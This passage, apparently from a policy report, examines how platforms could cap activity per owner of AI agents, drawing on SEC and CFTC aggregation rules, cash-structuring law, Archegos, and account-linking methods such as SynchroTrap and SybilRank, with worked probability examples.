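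Ramp limits, which restrict how quickly usage may grow, are only a partial substitute. Anthropic applies them to each organisation, so they slow one customer whose traffic suddenly grows tenfold but may have no effect on 50,000 customers who each send one more request than usual.

Chan and colleagues propose a way to apply population-wide measures to agents alone. A service would set up a separate channel for agents, which it could shut down in an emergency while people kept using the ordinary site. The emergency they give as an example is a worm, a malicious message that spreads from one agent to the next. The service could encourage agents to use the channel by giving them higher limits there than on the ordinary site. However, agents that stayed on the ordinary site would escape the shutdown, and Chan and colleagues suggest that attracting agents to a separate channel may become harder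 as agents get better at using sites built for people.

A cap on the population is the right tool when the harm depends on the total, as with server load or a sudden fall in prices. It doesn't make a ticket sale fairer, because the number of seats already caps the total and the dispute is over who gets them.

Many platforms need both kinds of limit, because the total they allow still has to be divided among users. Suppose a site allows agents 10,000 requests a minute in total and divides them equally among 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to one owner. That owner gets 10% of the total. If the site instead serves requests in the order they arrive, one owner with fast software could use up the whole allowance.

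Model developers have a larger role here than in limiting individual owners. If thousands of agents react to the same signal because of how their model was trained, the developer can change the model for all customers at once, without finding out whether any of them are related. Open-weight models are harder to correct because people can keep running the copies they have already downloaded.

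## Aggregation by owner in financial regulation

A cap per owner works only if someone can tell which accounts share an owner and add up their activity. US financial regulators have worked on this problem for decades, because a speculator can divide trades among accounts just as a ticket broker divides orders. They have had to define an owner precisely enough for a court to apply, and to decide who must add up the activity across accounts.

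### Rule 13h-1 and large traders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted Rule 13h-1 in 2011. Anyone who trades on a large scale must register with the SEC and give the resulting identification number to every broker they use. The rule does not limit how much they may trade. According to *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), the SEC document that introduced the rule, brokers' records at the time lacked trade times and a common identifier for each trader, which made it very hard to reconstruct events such as the sudden crash and recovery of share prices on 6 May 2010.

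Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a person becomes a large trader by trading at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a calendar month. The total covers exchange-listed shares and options in all the person's accounts, at all brokers, and adds sales to purchases. A fund that buys $12 million of shares through one account and sells $9 million through another on the same day has traded $21 million and must register, though its holdings have grown by only $3 million.

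To identify large traders, the SEC attributes trades to whoever has "investment discretion", meaning whoever decides what to buy and sell, even if someone else owns the money. If a manager trades $30 million a day for a pension fund, the SEC therefore counts the manager as a large trader rather than the pensioners. When employees choose the trades, the decision legally belongs to their employer. In some workplace pension plans, each member picks investments from a menu and a trustee places the orders. The SEC treats these members as exercising discretion, so the trustee doesn't become a large trader by carrying out thousands of small instructions.

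The SEC also adds up trading at the level of the ultimate parent company. A company that can vote 25% or more of another company's shares is presumed to control it, and must add the other's trading to its own. Subsidiaries report only their totals to the parent, so they need not reveal what they bought. Several firms objected that this would combine teams that make decisions independently, which would make it harder to see if one of them was manipulating the market. The SEC kept the parent-level count because it wanted to see all trading under common control.

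The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017) explains that each large trader gets an eight-digit number and can add a suffix for each division, as in 12345678-0001. The trader must tell every broker which accounts the number covers. Brokers attach it to those accounts, record the time of each trade, and have the records ready by the next morning in case the SEC asks for them. The large trader rule also forbids traders from splitting up accounts to avoid registering.

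Brokers must watch for large traders who have not registered. A broker that knows or has reason to know of one must assign its own identifying number to the account and keep details such as the customer's address and tax number. A broker satisfies the duty to watch if it has reasonable procedures for spotting customers who cross the threshold, treats them as unidentified large traders, and tells them they may need to register. It doesn't have to stop trading for them. SIFMA, a securities industry group, had argued that a duty to turn these customers away would send them to less careful brokers.

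Each broker needs to count only the trades it handles. If someone trades $15 million through each of three brokers in one day, the $45 million total is far over the daily threshold, but none of the brokers has reason to know. The rule therefore depends mainly on traders adding up their own activity and reporting it honestly.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The thresholds have stayed the same since 2011. In April 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on raising them fivefold, to 10 million shares or $100 million a day, with the same increase for the monthly figures. It also asked whether to end the brokers' duty to watch for unregistered traders. One commenter had called that duty ineffective because a broker can't see a customer's trading elsewhere. The commenter suggested that the SEC look for these traders itself in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades across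 US stock and options markets.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives each customer the same ID across brokers, so it could reveal a person trading $15 million at each of three brokers. But in 2026 the SEC approved removing large-trader numbers from the database, which makes it harder to check whether that person has registered as a large trader. A foreign customer who shows different identity documents to different brokers may also receive several IDs. Unlike large-trader numbers, customer IDs do not by themselves link subsidiaries to their parent company.

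Regulators have also given up some of the customer information in the CAT, partly because critics objected to the government holding personal data on ordinary investors. According to the law firm Katten, regulators now get customers' details mainly by requesting them from brokers through an older system. This protects privacy better but adds a step to adding up one owner's activity.

Khan (2026), an individual investor, asks for a smaller increase in *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds*, proposing to double the thresholds and then adjust them as the market grows. According to Khan, average daily volume rose from 7.8 billion shares in 2011 to 19.4 billion in 2026, so 2 million shares is now a much smaller part of the market. The petition's dollar figures are less convincing because they imply an average share price of about $4 in 2011 and $6 in 2026,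 which is far too low.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Congress would fund the database and that exchanges and brokers would continue to supply largely the same trade data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The plan concerns who runs and pays for the database, so it would not by itself change who counts as a large trader.

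### Position limits in futures markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, limits how many futures contracts one person may hold or control. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. The limit is meant to stop a speculator from holding enough contracts to demand more wheat than sellers can deliver, which would force the price up. Businesses that use futures to protect themselves against price changes can get exemptions.

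Under section 150.4 of the CFTC's regulations, as summarised in its *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), a person must add together the positions in every account whose trading they control and every account in which they own 10% or more. They must also include the positions of anyone they have agreed to act with, even if the agreement is only implied. The whole position normally counts, not just the owner's share, so an investor who owns 10% of a company with 1,000 contracts would add all 1,000.

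An investor can stay under a 10% ownership threshold by holding smaller stakes in many funds. For example, if an investor owns 9% of each of 20 funds that make the same trades, and each fund holds 1,000 contracts, no stake reaches the threshold, but the investor's combined share is 1,800 contracts. *Recent CFTC Rule Changes*, an article in The Hedge Fund Journal, describes the test that the CFTC added in 2016 for such cases. Anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts with "substantially identical" trading strategies must count those positions together, in proportion to their share. The test applies only when the same person has a stake in the accounts or controls them, so two unrelated people who trade alike keep separate limits.

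Related accounts can also keep separate limits if they trade independently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2017) lists the conditions for a company and a firm it partly owns. Neither may know the other's trading decisions or share the employees who make them. The two companies must use separately developed trading systems, work in separate places, and have written procedures to prevent them from sharing information about trades. A similar exemption covers client accounts that a firm hands over to an independent controller. It does not apply to contracts for physical goods in the final period before delivery, when a squeeze is most dangerous. None of these exemptions overrides the test for identical strategies.

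In practice, CFTC staff have made some aggregation requirements looser than the written rule. Ropes & Gray (2025) reports that staff extended a promise not to seek enforcement of certain requirements until a future rule on the subject takes effect. *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*, a summary by FindKnowDo, says the relief covers notices to the CFTC, partly owned companies, identical strategies and independent controllers.

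### An example with three funds

Suppose the limit for a commodity is 1,000 contracts, and a parent company owns all of Fund A, 40% of Fund B and 8% of Fund C. The parent runs A and B, and an unrelated firm runs C. Fund A holds 500 contracts, B holds 400 and C holds 300, all of them bets that the price will rise. The table shows the result of applying section 150.4 as written.

| Situation | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C | Parent's total |
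|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 500 | 400 | 0 | 900 |
| The parent also directs C's trading | 500 | 400 | 300 | 1,200 |
| The parent directs C, but an independent controller runs B | 500 | 0 | 300 | 800 |
| The parent does not direct C, but C uses the same strategy as A | 500 | 400 | 24 | 924 |

Only the second case breaks the limit. In the third case the three funds also hold 1,200 contracts in total, but the parent can no longer coordinate B's trades with those of the other funds. That coordination made the combined position dangerous, and the parent gets the extra allowance by giving it up. In the fourth case the parent adds 24 contracts, which is 8% of C's 300.

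Rule 13h-1 would treat the same group differently. Suppose that in one day A buys $9 million of shares, B sells $7 million and C buys $6 million. The parent's total is $16 million if it does not direct C. If it does, the total is $22 million and the parent must register. B's $7 million would still count if a separate team ran B, as long as the parent controls B. The SEC can count this broadly because being counted only leads to some paperwork. If the CFTC counted as broadly, firms that trade independently would have to share a limit.

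### Splitting cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A bank must combine cash deposits made on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. If it knows that someone deposited $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, it must report $11,000. Like Rule 13h-1, this is a reporting requirement, and it does not limit how much cash people may deposit.

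A depositor can easily stay below the daily total that triggers a report by depositing some of the money the next day or at a second bank. In 1986 Congress therefore made structuring a crime, which means breaking up a transaction to avoid the report. The law applies even if the depositor obtained the money legally and paid tax on it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

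In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf had brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Congress changed the law later that year, and prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew this was illegal.

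Honest businesses can have good reasons to keep deposits small, and a bank can't see those reasons from the deposits alone. Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer, had an insurance policy that covered only $10,000 in cash, so he deposited his cash before the till held more than that. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from his business in 2013. That year it also took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and thought that smaller deposits saved the bank trouble. The government never charged either of them with a crime, and both eventually got their money back.

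In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of IRS structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. By then, IRS policy already limited seizures of money from legal sources. In 2019 Congress wrote the limit into law, so the IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require banks to file a suspicious activity report.

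Any platform that treats activity just under a cap as evidence of evasion risks the same mistake, because honest customers also try to stay under limits. A hundred accounts that each stop at 99 requests may belong to one owner or to a hundred separate customers who are following the rules.

### Nominees, shell companies and ownership registers

Each of these rules aggregates by named owner, and an owner can supply someone else's name. A nominee holds an account or asset on another person's behalf. The strangers who sold Ticketmaster accounts to Key were in effect nominees. A shell company, which has no business of its own, can do the same. Foreign intermediaries also hide traders from US brokers. A broker may know only the foreign bank that sends the orders, and the SEC's Rule 13h-1 does not require the broker to identify the bank's customers.

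Ownership registers are supposed to help by recording the people behind each company. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the register would list only those with substantial control. Companies began reporting in January 2024, and FinCEN expected reports from about 32 million.

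In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and they could leave out any owners who were US persons. Investigators therefore lost what would have been the most direct way to find out whether two Delaware companies have the same owner. Ticket sites and AI providers lost less, because the register of owners was never open to the public.

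Britain's register of company owners is public, and in November 2025 the government began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identities. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022, ruling that it interfered too much with privacy. Even a complete register would list only companies and their declared owners, so it would not show whether a company secretly acts on someone else's instructions or which accounts it has opened on a website.

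### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, which managed Bill Hwang's personal fortune, concealed the size of its bets while dealing with several large banks under its own name. It invested mainly through total return swaps, in which a bank usually buys shares and passes any gain to the client, who pays a fee and covers any loss. Because the bank is the legal holder of the shares, the client stays out of the public filings that list large shareholders.

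If six banks each hold 10% of a company's shares against swaps with the same client, each bank sees a 10% position, but the client's real position is 60%. Prosecutors said Archegos's positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion in a year, and that at one point it controlled more than half of the freely traded shares of the media company ViacomCBS. When prices fell in March 2021, Archegos could not cover its losses. Its banks rushed to sell the same shares and together lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

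Each bank knew that Archegos was its client and could limit how much it lent. But no bank saw the total, and Archegos misled them about what it held elsewhere. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. Better use of Rule 13h-1 would probably not have prevented the collapse, because the rule covers listed shares and options but not swaps. Information collected under the rule also goes to the SEC, while the banks decided whether to lend more. Since November 2021, dealers have had to report such swaps to central repositories, so regulators at least have the data to add up.

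A company that runs agents could spread its activity over several AI providers under its own name, much as a cloud customer can stay under a threshold by renting from several companies.

### What agent platforms could borrow

Platforms could copy much of the wording of these rules. A platform's terms could apply one limit to all the accounts controlled by a customer and anyone who has agreed to act with that customer, and prohibit splitting to avoid the limit. Ticketmaster's policy already prohibited something similar, but this did not stop Key.

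The SEC's test of who decides may be useful for agents. If employees' trading decisions belong to their employer, an agent's decisions could belong to whoever deploys it. An app with 10,000 customers is a harder case. If each customer tells the agent exactly what to buy, the customers resemble the pension plan members who pick from a menu, and each should have a separate limit. If the app's developer decides what all the agents buy, the developer is closer to a fund manager. Many agents will fall between the two, for example when a customer asks for a cheap flight and the agent picks the airline.

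An exemption modeled on the one for independent trading could allow one company two limits if its agents shared no instructions, memory or management. But to check this, a platform would need access to the company's systems, which a regulator can demand much more easily than a ticket site can.

Enforcement is harder to copy because financial markets have licensed intermediaries that must keep records, customers with legal identities, and penalties that still apply to the owner after an account closes. The table compares financial markets with the platforms discussed earlier.

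| Setting | Licensed intermediary | Legal identity | Penalty beyond losing the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock and futures markets | Yes | Usually, though nominees and foreign intermediaries can hide it | Fines, trading bans and prison |
| Ticket sites | No | A name and a card, which may be someone else's | Fines under the BOTS Act, rarely imposed |
| AI model APIs | No | An organisation that the customer registers | Possible lawsuits, but many offenders are abroad |
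| Agent forums such as Moltbook | No | At most a social media account | Almost none |

AI providers are the closest equivalent to financial intermediaries because they already keep billing records and can refuse service. But they have no general duty to establish who owns each customer, and a reseller can stand between them and the real user. When the customer is a large business with a signed contract, though, the provider knows its legal name and can sue it, so a limit on the whole corporate group could work much as it does in finance.

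Voluntary registration is unlikely to work as well for caps as it does for Rule 13h-1. A trader who registers under that rule gives up some time and privacy but can still make every trade, and hiding would risk a penalty for little gain. If admitting to 50 accounts cut a customer's allowance by 98%, the customer would have a strong reason to hide them. The CFTC's limits create the same incentive, but traders who break them can be fined and banned from trading.

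If a platform let small users stay anonymous and asked for identification only above a threshold, an owner could avoid the threshold by opening more accounts. The SEC can start at $20 million because even the smallest brokerage account already has a name and usually a tax number attached.

The regulators also have more time than a ticket site. The SEC can still fine a trader if it takes a month to work out who was behind a series of trades, but after a month the concert may be over. The ticket site has to count buyers correctly before the sale, or be able to recover something from them afterwards.

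That second option requires a penalty larger than the loss of an account, because the owner has already allowed for that loss in deciding whether to open it. In the starting case of the break-even example, an extra account makes a profit of $20 before the service blocks it. A 5% chance of a $500 fine would cost the owner $25 on average and turn the profit into a loss. But the service can collect the fine only if it knows whom to pursue or has taken the money in advance.

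## Detecting accounts under common control

When an owner hasn't declared their accounts, a platform can try to infer from evidence which ones are theirs, which is called linking. The result is always a probability, because two accounts that order tickets from the same address with the same card may belong to one broker or to a married couple.

Linking usually takes five steps:

1. Collect signals, such as the IP address and card behind each order.
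2. Score pairs of accounts by how likely they are to have the same owner.
3. Group the linked pairs into clusters.
4. Review the clusters, often with human staff.
5. Act, for example by asking for identification, applying one limit to the whole cluster or closing the accounts.

### Kinds of signal

| Class | Examples | How informative a match is | Independent people who may match |
|---|---|---|---|
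| Payment | Card, bank account | Usually very | Families, colleagues with a company card |
| Device | Browser, fonts, screen size | Very for a rare setup, barely for a common one | People with the same model of laptop |
| Infrastructure | IP address, hosting company | Depends on how many people share it | Offices, universities, mobile customers |
| Timing | Sign-ups or orders minutes apart | Little for one match, much more for many | Everyone waiting for the same sale |
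| Behaviour | Typing, mouse movement, wording | Often very for people, less for AI agents | Users of the same agent software |
| Relationships | Invitations, endorsements, friendships | Depends on how hard honest links are to get | Friends, business partners |

How strongly a match between two accounts suggests common control depends mainly on how many unrelated accounts would also match. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) counted the people who logged in to Facebook from each IP address on one day. Most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. Sharing one of those busy addresses is almost no evidence that two accounts have a common owner.

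A browser fingerprint is a combination of details that a website can read, such as fonts, screen size and number of processor cores. Some fingerprints are more common than others. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected 57 different fingerprints from 56 students, but the most common one made up 12.5% of the data, about as much as seven students would have produced.

### Scoring a pair of accounts

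The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way to combine evidence from several signals in 1969, to find records in different files that described the same person. For each signal, the method uses two probabilities: *m*, the chance that two accounts with the same owner match, and *u*, the chance that two accounts with different owners match. A match multiplies the odds of a common owner by *m*/*u*, and a mismatch by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*).

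Suppose two accounts have the same IP address and browser fingerprint but different cards. The probabilities here are invented.

| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same IP address | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 3,000 |
| Same browser fingerprint | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 |
| Different cards | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.7 |

The different cards barely reduce the odds, because one owner can easily have several. Together, the three signals multiply the odds by 168,000.

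This evidence is not conclusive, because very few pairs of accounts have a common owner to begin with. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, including 20,000 Sybil identities split evenly among 200 owners. Only about one pair in 505,000 then has a common owner. The evidence raises the odds of common ownership to about one to three, or a 25% chance. If the two accounts also keep acting within minutes of each other, and that multiplies the odds by another 100, the chance rises to 97%.

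Multiplying the factors assumes that the signals are independent, which is often false. If the shared IP address belongs to an office that gives its staff identical laptops, half of all pairs of colleagues might have the same fingerprint. The fingerprint match would then multiply the odds by only 1.6 instead of 80, and the 25% chance of common control would fall to about 0.7%.

The probabilities are also hard to estimate. A platform learns *m* from owners it has already caught, who may have been more careless than the rest.

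### From pairs to clusters

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and a computer that scored a million pairs a second would need almost six days to score them all. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users when Cao and Yang's team worked on this problem. Scoring every pair of those users at the same speed would have taken about 5,700 years.

Platforms therefore compare only accounts that have something in common, such as an IP address. If a million accounts fall into 100,000 groups of ten, the platform has only 4.5 million pairs to score. But it never compares two accounts that share none of the chosen details. Large groups also still require a lot of computation, since 100,000 accounts at one address form about 5 billion pairs. Facebook divided such groups by time as well, because halving the size of a group cuts the number of pairs in it to about a quarter.

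The simplest way to form clusters is to group any accounts connected by a chain of links. If A links to B and B links to C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. A single false link can therefore merge two large clusters.

Suppose a platform has wrongly linked 150 students into one cluster through a university network and 120 employees into another through an office network. There are 18,000 possible student-employee pairs. If the platform wrongly links one such pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, there is an 83% chance of at least one link between the clusters. One student with a part-time job at the office could be enough to connect them. A platform that investigates only clusters of 200 or more would ignore the two separate clusters but investigate the merged cluster of 270.

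The platform can reduce the risk of grouping unrelated accounts together by requiring several links between two groups before merging them. This would also split some real Sybil clusters.

### SynchroTrap at Facebook

Cao and colleagues built a detection system called SynchroTrap on the observation that accounts working for one spammer tend to act at about the same time, while the timing of ordinary users varies more. The spammer's accounts act together because the spammer has a limited number of machines and often has customers who want results by a deadline.

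SynchroTrap counts an action from each of two accounts as a match if both actions involve the same IP address or target, such as a page to "like", and happen within a set time of each other. It calculates the accounts' similarity by dividing the number of matches by the total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. If each account took 20 actions and 15 of them match, the similarity is 15/(20 + 20 − 15), or 0.6. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, then groups all accounts connected through these links into clusters.

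In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than 2 million accounts in 1,156 campaigns across Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples from each of the five activities the system covered and confirmed at least 99% of the sampled accounts in each. If the samples were representative, about 9,000 of the accounts were false positives. Where Facebook already had other detectors, they had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

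The high accuracy came partly from ignoring small clusters. Facebook's staff set a minimum cluster size of 200 accounts, above which they found almost every account to be malicious. That minimum suited a social network fighting spam, but it would be too high to detect evasion of many purchase limits. Key, for example, allegedly used 49 accounts to buy tickets for a Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas.

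A bigger obstacle for ticket sites is that thousands of honest strangers try to buy the same thing within minutes of a sale opening. Similar timing is therefore weak evidence of common control unless the same accounts keep appearing together in sales for unrelated events.

The researchers also calculated an upper bound on the number of accounts that could act on one target without detection, however many the attacker had. For a week divided into one-hour windows, their formula gives about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true maximum is presumably far lower, but this bound is too high to be a practical guarantee.

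Some accounts under common control had been taken over from their original owners. Among the reviewed accounts that promoted rogue apps, 29% were fake, while attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by deceiving the owners. Closing all of these accounts would have punished many legitimate owners.

### Trust that spreads from known users

Relationships between accounts can reveal Sybil identities that never act at the same time. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes a system called SybilRank. It gives a fixed amount of trust to accounts that staff have checked and know to be real. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After a limited number of steps, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

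An account's trust is the chance that a random walk of a set length, moving from friend to friend and starting at a real user, ends at that account. A short walk will probably stay among real users if few friendships lead to fakes. A very long walk would end at each account with a probability proportional to its number of friends, so trust would no longer separate real users from fakes.

For example, suppose a network has 50,000 honest accounts and 5,000 Sybil identities, each with 20 friends, and only 100 friendships connect the two groups. If trust spreads evenly within each group, the average Sybil identity has about 2% as much trust as the average honest account after 20 steps. If each Sybil identity instead has one honest friend and 19 Sybil friends, the figure rises to about 66%, and the ranking would probably mix many Sybil identities with honest users. The method therefore depends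 on it being hard for Sybil identities to befriend honest users.

SybilRank was tested on an August 2011 snapshot of 11 million users at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Tuenti employed 14 people to review accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. In random samples from the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, about 90% were fake. At the staff's usual speed, reviewing all 200,000 would have taken about 570 hours and found about 180,000 fakes. Finding that many through user reports would have taken about 10,300 hours.

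Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fakes that had many real users as friends. They knew roughly how many fakes SybilRank had missed but could not publish the number. The trial is therefore good evidence that SybilRank was accurate near the bottom of the list, but the published results don't show what share of all fakes it found.

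Tuenti was also a favourable place to test the method. It admitted people only by invitation, so every fake had at least one friend. The researchers excluded very new users, who have few friends even when they are real. At RenRen, an open Chinese network, another team found that 70% of the fakes it detected had no links to other fakes, so a search for tight groups of fakes would have missed them.

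Later systems tried to detect fake accounts that befriend real users. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives those users' friendships less weight. At Tuenti, it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents a system for Facebook that uses people's responses to an account's friend requests to detect new fakes after only a few requests.

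These rankings estimate whether an account is fake but don't identify its owner. The 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts at Tuenti formed many separate clusters, presumably because they belonged to different attackers. To apply a cap per owner, Tuenti would still have had to work out which accounts shared an owner.

### What AI agents change

Older bots often revealed themselves by repeating the same text or clicks. An agent can word every message differently and do a task in a different order each time, so matching content is a weaker signal. But an owner's agents may still share a payment card, a network or a deadline, which is evidence of common control.

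Many agent owners make little effort to vary their accounts. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found one operation on Moltbook that had posted an identical token-minting message 2,411 times under 136 names. They looked for similar names, activity at the same times and duplicated content, and found signs of coordination in 3,734 of 27,269 agents (13.7%).

Li used a different test on 22,020 Moltbook agents and found that 31% belonged to groups with similar names. Li removed numbers and endings such as "bot" or "agent" from each name, then grouped agents if three or more had the same remaining name. One group had 125 agents named after "Gpt", which many unrelated people might have chosen. Neither percentage counts agents confirmed to share an owner, and the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the test.

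An agent's posts may also be weak evidence of who owns it. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that an owner's identity had no measurable effect on a Moltbook agent's behaviour. The topics of owners and their agents overlapped by only 1.9%.

#### Independent agents that look alike

Several studies from 2026 show that websites can recognise agent software accurately. Wang's team tested seven browsing agents and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated them almost perfectly from people and from each other. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, reached 100% accuracy with six agents on a test site. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies which of 14 language models an agent uses, with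 a score of up to 96%.

All of these results concern the product or the model, which thousands of unrelated people may use. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their system would treat two agents with the same backend and decision process as one. A platform that mistook such a match for evidence of a common owner would link the accounts of strangers.

The error could be large for Manus, an agent that runs in the cloud. It produced only five browser fingerprints in about 1,000 runs, and one of them appeared in 96.6% of the runs. If other customers' copies run on similar machines, two Manus sessions will match about 93% of the time whether or not they have the same owner. In the Fellegi-Sunter calculation, *m* and *u* are then equal, so a match should leave the odds of common ownership unchanged. A platform that used the *u* of 0.01 from the earlier example would multiply those odds by 93.

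Recognising the software can help prevent this mistake. Once a platform knows that two accounts use Manus, it can estimate *u* from other Manus users instead of the general public. It then needs evidence that differs between Manus customers, such as payment details. Agents that run on a customer's own computer are different, because their fingerprints mostly reflect that computer.

The accuracy figures come from small, controlled tests with particular versions of the software. Kang and colleagues did not test their system against people trying to defeat it, and they expect its accuracy to decline as agents change.

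#### Relationships between agents

Random walks from trusted accounts would have few links that indicate trust to follow on Moltbook. Of 148,273 pairs of agents that interacted, only 4.1% did so in both directions. An agent can reply to thousands of strangers with almost no effort, so a reply is much weaker evidence of trust than a friendship on Tuenti was.

Marketplaces where agents hire or endorse each other may offer better evidence. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a commercial registry that compares who has endorsed each agent. If two agents have nine endorsers each and share eight, they have eight of their ten distinct endorsers in common, an overlap of 0.8, which is the registry's threshold for linking them. Honest newcomers could easily reach that threshold, because two agents whose only endorsement comes from the same marketplace have an overlap of 1. The registry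 covers only dozens of agents, and Kroehl, who works for the company behind it, says nobody has tested the method under attack.

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes looking for tight clusters of agents that suddenly call each other much more often. A company whose agents work as a team could produce the same pattern, so the paper's proposal to audit suspicious clusters is sensible. The proposal would also limit newcomers' influence at first. The evidence for it comes from simulations.

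Other new methods do not need a visible relationship between accounts. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) starts with periods when a platform's overall figures look distorted, then finds accounts that keep appearing in those periods. It compares accounts with similar levels of activity, since a heavy user would appear in many such periods by chance. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) links cryptocurrency wallets by patterns in their transactions.

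Reid and colleagues classify behavioural detection as a recovery measure, for use after Sybil identities have got in. They treat binding each agent to a known person or organisation as the foundation. That order seems right for agents, because the signals that best identify an agent's software reveal little about its owner.

### How many flagged accounts are innocent

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when most accounts are honest. If 2% of a million accounts are Sybil identities, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 18,000 Sybil accounts and 9,800 honest ones.

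| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Independent users | 980,000 | 9,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 27,800 | 972,200 |

If 2% of a platform's million accounts are Sybil identities, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts will flag 18,000 accounts correctly and 9,800 wrongly, so about 35% of the flagged accounts will be innocent. If only 0.2% of the accounts were Sybil identities, the same detector would flag 1,800 correctly and 9,980 wrongly, so about 85% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. A platform therefore can't judge a detector from its error rates alone, and a detector that works well on a forum full of spam accounts may do badly on a site with few Sybil identities.

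Human review can remove many of the mistakes. If reviewers clear 90% of the innocent accounts and wrongly clear 5% of the Sybil identities, 980 innocent accounts and 17,100 Sybil identities remain flagged, and the innocent share falls to about 5%. At 300 accounts an hour, the middle of the range for Tuenti's staff, the review would take about 93 hours. But reviewers may do worse on a group of agents than on a fake profile, because the agents have no photograph or personal history to check.

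People who share networks and devices are also much more likely to be wrongly flagged than people who live alone and use their own laptop. A family of four may have one address, one computer and one card, so their accounts look like one person's on almost every signal. Excluding small clusters of accounts would spare most families, but students in a large dormitory would still be at risk.

### Choosing a response

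The right response depends on how certain the platform is that an account is a Sybil identity and how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that it is one, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *H* the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Suppose stopping a Sybil identity is worth $20 and a wrongful ban costs an innocent user $200. The platform should then ban an account only if it is at least 91% sure that the account is a Sybil identity. If applying one limit to the whole cluster would cost an innocent member only $10, the platform needs to be just 33% sure. The flagged accounts in the base-rate example are 65% likely to be Sybil identities, which would justify a shared limit but not a ban.

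The harm of a shared limit grows with the size of the cluster. A family of four might not notice having to share a limit of six concert tickets, but five thousand students would have good reason to complain.

When SynchroTrap detected suspicious accounts, Facebook challenged them with a CAPTCHA or a text message and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster. This protected the real owners of hijacked accounts, but for each type of activity it monitored, SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the detected accounts a second time, in some cases because someone had passed the challenge. CAPTCHAs are even weaker against agents. Fayolle and colleagues found that some agents got past every defence they tested, including CAPTCHAs, and a correct answer doesn't show who owns the account.

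A wrongly linked user also needs a way to appeal, which is hard because they have to show that they do not control somebody else's account. Proving that they are a real person is not enough, because brokers also buy accounts from real people. The platform could tell the user what kind of evidence it used, such as a shared card or network, without revealing the exact rule to brokers, and have a person review the user's reply. A ticket seller would also need to hold the disputed tickets during the appeal, since winning after the concert would be of little use.

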